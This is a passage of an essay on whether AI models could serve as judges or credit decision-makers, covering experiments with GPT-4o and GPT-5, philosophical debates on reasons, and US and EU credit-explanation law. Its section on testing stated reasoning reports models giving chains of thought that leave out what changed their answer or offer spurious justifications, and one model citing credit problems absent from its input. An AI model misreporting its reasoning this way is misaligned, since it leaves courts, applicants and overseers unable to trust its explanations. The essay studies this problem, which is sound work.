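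The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant, which made four versions of the case. Some judges received an earlier decision by the tribunal that did not require specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction, while others received one that did, which favoured overturning it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or an unrepentant Serb who mocked the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students. Posner and Saran gave it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 times, 25 for each version.

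Their published results work out to roughly these shares of each group that upheld the conviction:

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Precedent affected the decisions of both the model and the students, but whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference. The judges did roughly the reverse. When precedent favoured upholding the conviction, all of them upheld it for the unrepentant Serb, but most overturned it for the remorseful Croat. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations.

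The model followed precedent less closely than this summary suggests, upholding about three-quarters of the convictions that precedent favoured overturning. Posner and Saran suspect it was biased towards upholding convictions because most real appeals fail and it learned from texts about those appeals. The students followed precedent more closely.

The judges' figures are also fragile. With about eight judges per version, a single vote moves a percentage by about 12 points. The judges upheld *more* convictions when precedent favoured overturning them, which fits no theory of judging and may be an accident of the small sample. They had about an hour for the task, and three of them voted against the result their own explanations supported, which Spamann and Klöhn corrected in the data. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who ignored it did not break the law.

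GPT-4o could not process the whole file because the trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising may have removed the details that made the defendant sympathetic. That seems unlikely, since they say those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which the model received in full. The summaries could more easily have obscured the precedent.

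Posner and Saran also tried to make the model less formalist. They told it that real judges consider sympathy, and it mentioned the defendant's good works only to dismiss them. They gave it Fuller's story, and it predicted that some of the fictional judges would overturn the conviction. But when they told it to decide the case as a realist, it upheld the conviction every time and gave policy reasons for the existing law. It was no better at predicting judges' decisions. When they asked it how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 in every version of the case.

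They then reran the original test with six newer models and with GPT-4o at different randomness settings. In 12 of these 14 reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. A few of the models that read the full documents reacted to sympathy, though not consistently. Llama 4 Scout favoured the remorseful man, Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro treated the two men alike.

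### A car accident

A war crimes appeal is unusual, so in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) the same researchers turned to an ordinary dispute over which state's law governs an accident, the kind D'Amato had chosen for his regression. A passenger is severely injured in a friend's car, and a court values her pain and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other.

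Daniel Klerman and Spamann had already given this case to 61 federal judges. Half of the versions placed the court in Wyoming, whose rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. The others placed it in South Dakota, whose standard favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic.

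OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

The 52% figure understates how well the judges did. Averaged across the versions, they followed Wyoming's rule about 77% of the time and South Dakota's standard about 45% of the time. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct answer. One judge chose Kansas because the friends had rented the car there, the accident had happened there and Kansas hospitals had treated the passenger. The standard allows judges to weigh those facts, so this choice is hard to call a mistake. Wyoming's rule gives a fairer comparison, and GPT-5 still did better than the judges under it.

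Some judges misread where the passenger lived, and others seem to have avoided the cap. The law called for the cap in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%, and they avoided it more often under the standard, which gave them more discretion. When Wyoming's rule led to the cap, all of the judges followed the rule if the driver was the sympathetic party, but only about a third did if the passenger was. However, these groups were very small, and sympathy had no significant effect across the whole experiment.

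Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both friends lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest models in these experiments, and there seem to be no comparable results yet for the models of late 2026. The two hundred runs are repeated answers from one model, not the views of two hundred judges. They show that GPT-5 handles this file reliably when given both sides' arguments and all the relevant sources. Models have looked less dependable when asked what the words of a legal text ordinarily mean. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that their readings were unstable and did not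 match people's. But *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that leading models come about as close to the average human answer on legal questions as a typical person does.

### Law or justice, but not both

The largest comparison so far suggests that the problem is more an inability to weigh rules against other considerations than an attachment to rules. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. They ran six experiments, comprising about 50,000 decisions, using short invented cases in which law and justice conflicted. The people balanced the two considerations. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference, and asking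 the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them only somewhat less rigid.

If a court used such a model, whoever wrote its instructions would settle the conflict between law and justice once, for every case. *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024) argues more generally that using AI to decide legal questions moves value judgements to another stage rather than removing them. Unlike a judge, whoever writes the instructions has to decide how far to bend a rule before hearing about the person it affects.

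Standards cause a related difficulty. Patel and colleagues asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked about 250 people the same questions, and another 250 or so for the *ideal* amount. The models' answers generally fell within the range of the human answers but varied much less. Nearly every model answered 24 hours for the landlord's notice, as if the law had fixed a number.

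Some of the models' answers favoured authorities or companies more than people's answers did. The median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. For a traffic stop, the medians were 12 minutes for people and 15 for models. The models' answers also let employers bar former staff from working for competitors for 12 months, compared with 6 for people's, and tended to accept a higher interest rate on a loan. Patel and colleagues consider none of the gaps extreme, which is hard to accept for a ninefold difference in detention. The models may have been reproducing a legal rule, since American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order. That would explain the number, but it would also confirm that the models were using a rule to answer a question about what is reasonable.

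The study could not test how well a model applies a standard to a particular person, because its questions included no facts about the landlord or the tenant and required only a number as an answer.

Personal appeals sometimes influence language models. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models playing jurors responded to a defendant's emotion and remorse much as human jurors do. Playing a juror and playing an appeal judge may draw on different parts of what a model has learned. If so, a model's formalism depends partly on the role the prompt assigns, and a developer might be able to change it.

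### Skill or error

King's E-Lab's *'Judement is Turned Backwards and Justice Standeth Afar Off'* presents the case that applying the law takes skill. It describes magistrates as interpreters of the law who use practical wisdom, informed by life experience, to weigh doubtful evidence and consider a decision's wider effects. Posner leans the same way. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he observed in an April 2026 lecture that law students, like AI judges, are formalists, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran conclude in their war crimes study that a model that decides like a student must be a worse judge than the professionals.

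The experiment is poor evidence in defence of human discretion. Judges know more than students do, but not every habit they acquire with experience is an improvement. The general's conduct after the war has little bearing on whether he helped to commit crimes during it, although a judge might take remorse as a hint about what he had intended. Courts normally consider remorse at sentencing, and a judge who overturns a conviction because of it may erase a correct finding of guilt. The sympathetic defendant was also a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of compassion and prejudice.

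The judges who avoided the damages cap had a more respectable motive, because they thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman two-thirds of what a court had found her injuries to be worth. But the legislature must have had badly injured people in mind, since a cap of $250,000 affects only people whose suffering a court values at more than that. The judges were therefore resisting the rule rather than fitting it to an unforeseen case, which is what Aristotle meant by equity. Avoiding the cap would also have required the driver to pay about half of the $750,000 himself.

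Realists reply that this kind of resistance improves the law. The supreme courts of fourteen American states have struck down caps on such damages. Kansas's own court did so in 2019, a year or two after the judges took part in the experiment, finding that the cap violated the right to a jury trial. A machine that always applied the existing rule would not create pressure to change the law. Posner and Saran extend the argument to New York's bail judges, who partly undermined a statute by considering more than the risk that a defendant would miss court. They suggest that we might see this as a normal part of the legal system, since it helps avoid absurd or unpopular results.

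A formalist can answer that the Kansas court changed the law openly, for everyone, and explained why. The judges in the experiment changed it for one passenger by choosing a different state's law. The New York judges are also an awkward example for the realist, because their departures led them to jail many low-risk people facing serious charges.

Some departures are therefore worth much more than others, and a court considering replacement needs to know which kinds its own judges make. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made predictions worse by overriding the algorithm. A few did not, so some judges may have the skill to make good exceptions, but far more are confident enough to make them. This finding supports replacing judges only where accurate prediction is the sole aim. A judge who lets an ambulance into the park despite a ban on vehicles is relying on the purpose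 of the rule rather than on a better prediction.

Mercy fits this test least well. If an offender deserves the full penalty, we cannot judge leniency correct or incorrect by checking it against what the law requires. A programmer could tell an algorithm to reduce the sentence of every first offender who cares for a sick parent, but the reduction would then be another rule, and the next such offender could demand it. Sparing one offender in fifty at random would be leniency without concern for the person spared. An algorithm can therefore produce lighter sentences, but these are probably not acts of mercy unless someone has considered the offender and chosen to relent. Formalists may not object, since they would rather leave mercy to a governor or president.

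### Individuals and statistical classes

Many people feel that a court should judge each defendant as an individual. Eric Loomis appealed to this principle after a Wisconsin judge considered his COMPAS score before sending him to prison. He argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the score described groups of offenders. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, but held that a judge may not treat such a score as the deciding factor.

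The usual reply is that people also generalise when they judge a case. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended this view in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A magistrate who releases a man because he has a steady job relies on a belief about people with steady jobs. Even the public defender's point about the letter sent to the wrong address works only because people who receive no notice generally do not turn up. If it is wrong to generalise, magistrates do wrong every day, and with less evidence than the designers of a score have.

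The reply defeats the claim that humans judge individuals while machines judge classes, but three narrower complaints survive it.

One objection concerns the choice of facts. The 22-year-old in Houston gets a worse score partly because of his age, which he did not choose and cannot change, whereas his earlier theft charge concerns something he is alleged to have done. A defendant can reasonably object more strongly to the use of his age than to the use of the charge, even if both predict equally well. A designer can meet this objection by removing the disputed inputs, though this makes the score somewhat less accurate. A magistrate who distrusts young men is open to the same objection and is harder to correct.

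Another is that the list of facts is closed. The Public Safety Assessment treats any two people with the same nine facts as identical. Designers can add facts, but each addition leaves fewer past cases to learn from. The typical error in an estimated risk *p* based on *n* similar cases is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 120 of 400 earlier defendants with the same record as the current defendant missed court, the estimated chance that he will miss court is 30%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If only ten of those 400 had also moved house just before the court wrote to them, as he had, and three of the ten missed court, the estimate is still 30%, but the standard error is about 14 points. A group that matched him in every respect would contain only him, so it would provide no statistics.

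A magistrate can ask why a defendant missed court. If he never received the letter telling him the date, his absence is weak evidence of whether he will come when he does know it. The magistrate is still generalising, but from an understanding of causes rather than a count of similar people. A language model could draw the same inference if someone told it about the letter, but a points table could not, because it has nowhere to enter that information.

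The remaining complaint is that detaining the man on a prediction gives up on him. This counts against all such detention, whether a magistrate or an algorithm makes the prediction. A score of 5 places him in a group of people of whom a certain share will be arrested again, but he may be determined not to be one of them. Some philosophers argue that respect requires us to leave room for this choice. A magistrate who detains him because of his record leaves no more room for it than one who relies on the score.

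### The applicant who fits no category

In lending, most of the harm comes from the closed list. The woman who wanted to replace her car had spent only six weeks in her job, after eleven years in the previous one. Many past borrowers with six weeks in a job had probably been in and out of work, and the lender's model assigned her the same risk as them. A loan officer who heard her story would see that her short time in the job was not a sign of unstable employment. People who have recently immigrated, divorced or started a business can have the same difficulty, since their records are thin or out of date.

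A lender may know this and still choose not to review refused applications. The car lender from the threshold calculation gains $500 on a repaid loan and loses $4,500 on a default. Suppose it costs $40 to have a person review a refused application, and one refused applicant in ten has a true risk of only 3%. A loan to that applicant earns 0.97 × $500 − 0.03 × $4,500, or $350 on average. Finding her takes ten reviews, which cost $400, so the lender loses $50. If going without a car would cost her $700, the reviews would leave the two of them $650 better off in total, but the lender has no reason to count her gain.

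These numbers are invented, but they show why automation can make individual treatment scarcer even when nobody objects to it. They also suggest that cheap language models could help, since a model could take account of an applicant's one-sentence explanation of her job history for a fraction of a cent. But a model that responds to good explanations can also be swayed by invented ones. Researchers in Ireland found that the quality of the legal argument could sway every major AI model they tested as a judge, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study* (2026). Loan officers can be persuaded too, but an applicant cannot try a thousand stories on a loan officer to find out which one works. A lender would have to check the story, for instance by asking the previous employer, which would bring back some of the cost.

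After making a loan, a lender may have to decide whether to show mercy. A borrower who loses her job may ask to pause her payments, and the contract usually entitles the lender to refuse. In related experiments that Katz describes on his research page, *AI and the Law*, people sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss when a contract partner fell into real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right. A bank employee who forgives a debt is giving away the bank's money, so the bank's owners may prefer the model. But if a bank let such a model decide these requests without a hardship policy, strict enforcement would become the bank's policy, perhaps without anyone there having chosen it.

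## Giving reasons for a decision

A borrower whose bank refuses to pause her payments will want to know why, and so will a man whom a magistrate sends to jail. The explanation could be what caused the decision, what the decision-maker thought favoured it, what the decision-maker put on record, or what makes it right.

In the Houston bail hearing, the *causes* of the secured bond are everything that led to it, including the facts in the file, the activity in the magistrate's brain and perhaps the magistrate's hunger. The *operative reason* is the consideration that moved the magistrate, which might be the man's sullen manner. The *stated reasons* are the missed court date and the second arrest. A *justifying reason*, if there is one, is a fact that makes the order right under the law, such as a risk of flight that no milder condition would control.

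If the court based its order on the man's manner, and he really was likely to disappear, the order was justified but the record is misleading. If the court based it on the missed date, the record is accurate but the justification is poor, because the court had sent the notice to the wrong address. An appeal court mostly sees the stated reasons, so it can spot a poor justification much more easily than a misleading record.

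Like a human decision, an algorithm's output has causes, and software can print reasons next to it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether an algorithm can have operative reasons, meaning the reasons for which a decision is actually made, and about whether this should matter to a court.

### Volokh's persuasion test

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Eugene Volokh (2019) thinks we should decide whether to make a program a judge by how persuasive its legal opinions are. He proposes a blind contest, named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads them without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human's do. It need not match the best judge, because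 it would be replacing average ones.

Volokh chose persuasion over correctness because experts disagree about which rulings are correct, and one expert may find several rulings defensible. Each of them can still report whether an opinion was convincing. The program would write the best opinion it could for every possible result and then compare them. If M(r) is its most persuasive opinion for result r, and P measures how persuasive an opinion is, then

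chosen result = the r with the highest P(M(r))

If the best opinion for a personal bond would persuade seven of the ten panel members and the best one for a secured bond would persuade five, the man is released on a personal bond. Volokh has a different test for questions of fact. The organisers would pick cases in which they know the truth, for instance because irrefutable evidence turned up later, and count how often the program gets the facts right.

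Volokh cares little about the method an AI judge uses, and illustrates this with two imaginary designs. Judge Hal uses the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them by comparing each with the precedents. Volokh prefers Robby if it persuades the panel more often. He asks an AI judge only for stated reasons that justify its ruling, not for the operative reasons that led to it.

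A persuasive opinion may still be wrong. Volokh replies that the retired judges on the panel have decades of practice in resisting manipulation, and that if an opinion persuades them, they have accepted its reasoning. But that practice was with human advocates, and a program that can search millions of drafts for whatever sways experts may find weaknesses in the judges that no advocate ever found. The judges would also need to know the case file well, because a fluent opinion that leaves out an awkward fact can be very convincing.

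Richard Susskind (2018), in *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'*, applies a similar idea to all the professions. Susskind, then technology adviser to the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, once told two thousand neurosurgeons that what patients really want is health, not neurosurgeons. He thinks litigants likewise want their disputes "resolved fairly and with finality" rather than courts. He grants that some ways of working might be valuable in themselves, but he struggles to think of one and does not generally count the courtroom. His 2025 book sorts people into process-thinkers, who ask how a system works, and outcome-thinkers, who ask what it delivers. His examples, according to *Why Some People Get AI Wrong* (2025), are Noam Chomsky, who considers AI almost worthless, and Henry Kissinger, who praised it lavishly.

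The comparison with surgery fits courts less well because courts are supposed to resolve disputes fairly. Whether a tumour is gone doesn't depend on how the surgeon removed it. But a judge who decides a case by tossing a coin has not resolved the dispute fairly, even if the coin favours the party who was in the right. People who judge decisions by their outcomes can count fair treatment as one of those outcomes, but then they have to look at the process to find out whether the court delivered it.

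### Matching the law and following it

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas distinguishes conforming to a rule, which requires only the right behaviour, from being guided by it. A driver whose van cannot exceed 40 miles an hour conforms to a limit of 45 without thinking about it.

Tasioulas sets aside mercy, equity and democracy and considers only whether official decisions match the law that the state has announced. He deliberately chooses a standard that favours algorithms, since a tireless, consistent machine ought to do well at it. He thinks the match matters because it lets people take the law into account when they decide what to do, and so respects their ability to act on reasons. A litigant who receives a decision with legal reasons can check it, challenge it, and see how the court dealt with her arguments. If those reasons really produced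 the decision, she also knows that it did not match the law by coincidence.

Tasioulas takes his model from a passage in Plato's *Laws* about two doctors. The slaves' doctor rushes from one patient to the next, prescribes by trial and error, and explains nothing. The free citizens' doctor investigates the illness, learns from the patient and their friends, and prescribes only once the patient agrees. Tasioulas likens the slaves' doctor to a machine-learning system trained on a vast amount of data.

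Tasioulas worries first that people may be unable to get or understand an explanation for a decision. The explanation may be a trade secret, unknown to anyone, or too technical for the person concerned. Disclosure rules and simpler models could reduce these problems. A second worry is that the explanation may be of the wrong kind. Researchers found that a program trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the picture. Lex Machina, which apparently predicts success in American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, uses facts such as the names of the judges and law firms, which do not justify ruling against anyone. Finally, a system may give a good legal justification that had no influence on the decision. Tasioulas calls this "fool's gold" and points out that sometimes one system makes the decision and a separate one writes the explanation.

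Even people who care only about outcomes should worry about a method that matches the law by luck, because it will fail when the cases change, as GPT-4.1's did in the Wyoming versions of the car accident case. Volokh can address that worry by testing on more cases, but testing does not answer the claim that people deserve a decision based on the law even if the results would never differ. Tasioulas does not claim that this value always outweighs better results. Many patients, for example, would choose the slaves' doctor if he cured twice as many people. Tasioulas expects the balance to vary from one area of law to another.

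### The Martian and the syntax monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that an AI judge would be defective even if it never made a mistake. He imagines a Martian who knows the state of every particle in the universe and can therefore predict, word for word, what a human judge would write, and a syntax monster that predicts this just as accurately from statistical patterns in existing texts. Both then become judges.

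Suppose the Martian or the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can truthfully answer only that, given the arrangement of particles, a human judge's printer would have produced that order. The monster can answer only that certain patterns of words go with certain others. Neither answer is even an attempt to show that Tom *ought* to pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and walk away. The monster could still replace an economist who forecasts the market, because a forecast does not need that kind of reason.

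The argument comes down to three steps.

1. Human decisions can easily rest, at least in part, on a rule, a precedent or some other legal value.
2. A legal decision that rests on nothing of the kind is undesirable.
3. AI decisions rest only on correlations, so they are undesirable in a way that human decisions need not be.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi deliberately sets the standard so low that even a judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets it. Attaching a persuasive opinion to the monster's ruling does not help, because the ruling was not based on that opinion. Against Volokh, he adds that many cases have no right result until a court settles them, so a result is right partly because a defensible process produced it.

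Language models that reason in text make step 3 doubtful. Before answering, such a model writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, which help determine the text that follows. If it writes that the notice went to an old address and the absence therefore shows little, that sentence becomes an input to the ruling. A rule or precedent can become an input in the same way.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that all AI of this kind, present or future, only predicts what people would regard as correct. A program that moderates social media, for example, predicts which posts a human moderator would flag. This describes the moderation program well, but developers also train language models by rewarding answers that a checker confirms, regardless of what a person would have written. A prediction can also depend on a rule. In the car accident case, GPT-5 correctly changed its answer when the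 governing law changed, as a human judge who applies the law mechanically would.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that the law entered the model only as one more pattern of words. But when critics make a parallel argument about people, that a judge's brain also runs on processes that have nothing to do with law, he answers that legal reasoning happens at a higher level than those processes. A defender of language models can ask why it could not also happen at a higher level than the model's statistics. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that human reasoning cannot be reduced to brain processes, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of its circuits. If his argument needs that premise, it depends on a disputed theory of the mind, although he presents it as making no assumptions about how brains work.

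So the argument does not rule out every possible AI judge. It works best against systems that resemble the monster, such as a decision tree fitted to one magistrate's past rulings. For a language model, much depends on whether the reasons it writes down are the ones that determine its answer, which researchers can test.

### Testing a model's stated reasoning

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. To test this, they can ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with the options reordered or with a suggested answer in the prompt. If the answer changes and the written reasoning never mentions the change to the prompt, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. A survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), reports that models often do this, and that they sometimes give spurious reasoning for the answer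 the change favoured. Models can also correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written steps.

Researchers can also alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it. If none of these changes affects the answer, the answer probably did not depend on the written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models may keep writing long after their answer is fixed, and that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot perform well without it. *Lie to Me* (2026) stresses that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on mathematics problems is weak evidence that a model's reasoning about bail is faithful.

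*Position* (2026) describes what may be the most useful test for a court, which is to change the facts given as decisive in the model's explanation and run the case again. Suppose a model orders a secured bond and the deciding factor in its explanation is a missed court date. If the model still orders a secured bond after the tester deletes the missed date, the date was not decisive. The tester can then change something absent from the explanation, such as the defendant's neighbourhood, and see whether the ruling changes. Some stated reasons can be rejected without a test. In the mortgage experiments, one model cited credit problems although its input included no credit history.

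Developers can use such tests in training by rewarding a model when its behaviour matches its stated reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists several recent attempts and treats it as an open question whether training a model to do well on one measure of faithfulness also improves it on others. Another approach is to translate the question into computer code and run it, so that the answer has to follow from the steps in the code. *Lie to Me* notes that this fails for open-ended questions that nobody can translate, so the approach would suit calculating a late fee better than deciding whether to grant bail.

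Most of this research uses test questions rather than court files, so it doesn't provide an error rate for legal rulings. But it is enough reason for a court not to treat a model's chain of thought as a record of why the model ruled as it did.

### The double standard

Human judges would not do well on these tests either. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned the sympathy that seems to have swayed them, and the English magistrates in Dhami's research followed the prosecution and the police more than the facts of the case. Volokh says people often cannot be sure why they reached a judgement, and then offer explanations they hope will persuade.

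Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. The philosopher Scott Hill opposes their reasoning in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. As he summarises it, opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, so it is a mistake to demand that it be more transparent.

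A model's decisions are easier to test than a magistrate's. A tester can run a model a thousand times on the same file with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes, but a magistrate who heard a case again would remember the first hearing.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges also lack real reasons, this undermines human courts without helping the case for AI judges. This is true, but it does not help him much. Somebody has to decide whether the man goes home, and if neither the magistrate nor the machine decides for proper reasons, it seems sensible to choose whichever gets better results. His stronger reply is to deny that human judges lack real reasons. A magistrate may misreport some motives and still apply the statute because it is the statute, and people can usually tell a much better decision from a much worse one.

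Tasioulas offers two further replies. The first is that people share a human nature, which helps them interpret one another, so even a judge's hidden motives are of a familiar kind. A defence lawyer can recognise when a magistrate is tired or dislikes a client, but has no similar understanding of a neural network. The second is that a human judge might decide for the right reasons, and Tasioulas thinks even this possibility is valuable because it gives litigants something to hope for. That hope is little comfort to someone in prison, but the possibility also has a practical benefit, because colleagues and appeal courts can criticise a judge who falls short, and the judge may take the criticism to heart.

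Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, identifying two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Scale is one reason for a stricter standard. A magistrate's hidden prejudice affects the people who come before that magistrate, while the same flaw in a model could affect every defendant in a state.

Juries are a problem for the view that legitimate decisions require reasons. They deliberate in secret and usually give no reasons, yet many people regard their verdicts as legitimate. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and suggests two replies. One is that juries settle only questions of fact, and the other is that each juror has reasons even if the verdict as a whole has none. He admits that neither may be fully satisfactory. If both fail, he might have to limit his case to trials without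 a jury.

Written reasons are useful even when they are insincere. A magistrate who writes that one missed court date justifies a secured bond gives the defense lawyer something to appeal against, and will look inconsistent if the next defendant with one missed court date is released without bond. Judges also sometimes change their minds because they cannot write a convincing opinion for the result they first intended. A machine-written opinion could also provide grounds for appeal and expose inconsistency, but it could test the decision in this way only if writing it could still change the ruling.

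### A court's duty to give reasons

Courts in many countries have a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions, and some lawyers think this duty limits how far a court may automate. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that giving reasons is part of what makes an act judicial, according to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). On this view, a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification that is specific to the case and open to review. Software may summarise evidence and support the judge, but it may not replace the judge, because its correlations are not reasons about the particular case.

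A strict requirement that the judge *write* the justification is hard to defend. The English judge Colin Birss once asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the paragraph it produced in his judgment. *“Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) reports his explanation that he already knew the answer and had been about to write a similar paragraph himself. If he was right about that, he used a machine's words to state the reason he already had. Law clerks have long drafted opinions for judges in much the same way. The important thing seems to be that the judge had reached the view independently and could defend it without the draft. A judge who asks a machine for a ruling, finds the draft plausible and signs it may also be able to defend it, but it is much less clear that the reasons in the draft were ever the judge's.

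De Oliveira's claim that software cannot supply case-specific reasons faces the same difficulty as the syntax monster argument, because a language model can discuss details such as the letter that went to the wrong address. His position then depends on requiring a human to write the reasons, and a duty to give reasons does not by itself establish that requirement. The duty does rule out some replacements of human judgement. For example, a court with this duty could not let the Public Safety Assessment set bail alone, since a score of 5 is not an argument that anyone can answer. Some decisions, such as jury verdicts, carry no duty to give reasons.

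### Explaining a refusal of credit

American lenders have a narrower duty to give reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes the further requirement that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In this respect the duty is stricter than Volokh's standard for an AI judge, which would allow any reasons that support the result, whether or not they produced it.

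The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of these rules, has applied them to algorithms. In 2022 it stated that a lender is not excused because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) states that lenders may not simply tick reasons on the agency's sample form if those reasons fail to identify what actually counted against the applicant.

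The basic duty was still in force in late 2026. The CFPB withdrew guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which guidance only interprets. The agency also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal letters. The most important removes claims that a neutral-looking rule has a discriminatory effect.

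The woman who wanted $12,000 to replace her car shows what such a letter can do. Her lender estimated a 9% risk of default and refuses everyone above 8%. Suppose its model starts from the average applicant and adds or subtracts percentage points for each fact:

| | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Average applicant | 5.0% |
| Six weeks in current job | +2.4 |
| Card balances near the limit | +1.6 |
| One late payment on record | +1.2 |
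| Good income | −1.2 |
| Her estimate | 9.0% |

The software picks the two facts that raised her risk most, so the letter lists short employment and high card balances. The choice depends on whom she is compared with, and Regulation B's official commentary also lets a lender compare her with applicants who only just passed. If their jobs typically add 1.2 points and their card balances 0.2, her job adds 1.2 points more than theirs and her balances add 1.4 more, so the balances move to the top of the list. In a model that combines hundreds of trees, the contributions do not add up like this. The software has to estimate them, and different methods can give different answers.

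If she pays her card balances down to the average, her estimate falls to 7.4% and the lender should approve her. The letter does not mention the late payment, which may belong to someone with a similar name. If it does, correcting the error would also be enough, because her estimate would fall to 7.8%. She has to check her credit report to find it. Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* explains that she can get a free copy from the reporting company named in the letter if she asks within 60 days, and can then dispute mistakes. If a lender's first notice gives no reasons, an applicant has 60 days to ask for them in writing and the lender has 30 days to reply, according to plainstamp's *CFPB Circular 2023-03*.

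Other data can be harder to check. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies for unfair practices. The rights of a borrower who is refused credit over a rent record also depend on how the lender obtained it.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go further by requiring banks to tell customers when AI is involved in a decision about them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The woman would then see the late payment without having to guess that it was there. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*), so they may help a borrower whose request to pause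 payments an algorithm turns down.

In February 2025 the European Court of Justice interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that a person in this position can demand an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling binds courts throughout the European Union as long as the relevant wording of the regulation stands.

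The woman could learn from an explanation of this kind that average card balances would have brought her to 7.4%, which is more useful than the words "high card balances". But the American and European duties both concern what the lender's system did with her data. The record of her six weeks in the job is accurate, so she has nothing to correct, and neither duty requires the lender to consider the eleven years before that.

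## Hearing the person affected

The 22-year-old in Houston had a public defender to speak for him, while the woman who applied for a car loan could only fill in a form. His hearing did not keep him out of jail, so if a hearing matters only when it changes the result, he was no better off than she was.

### What a hearing does

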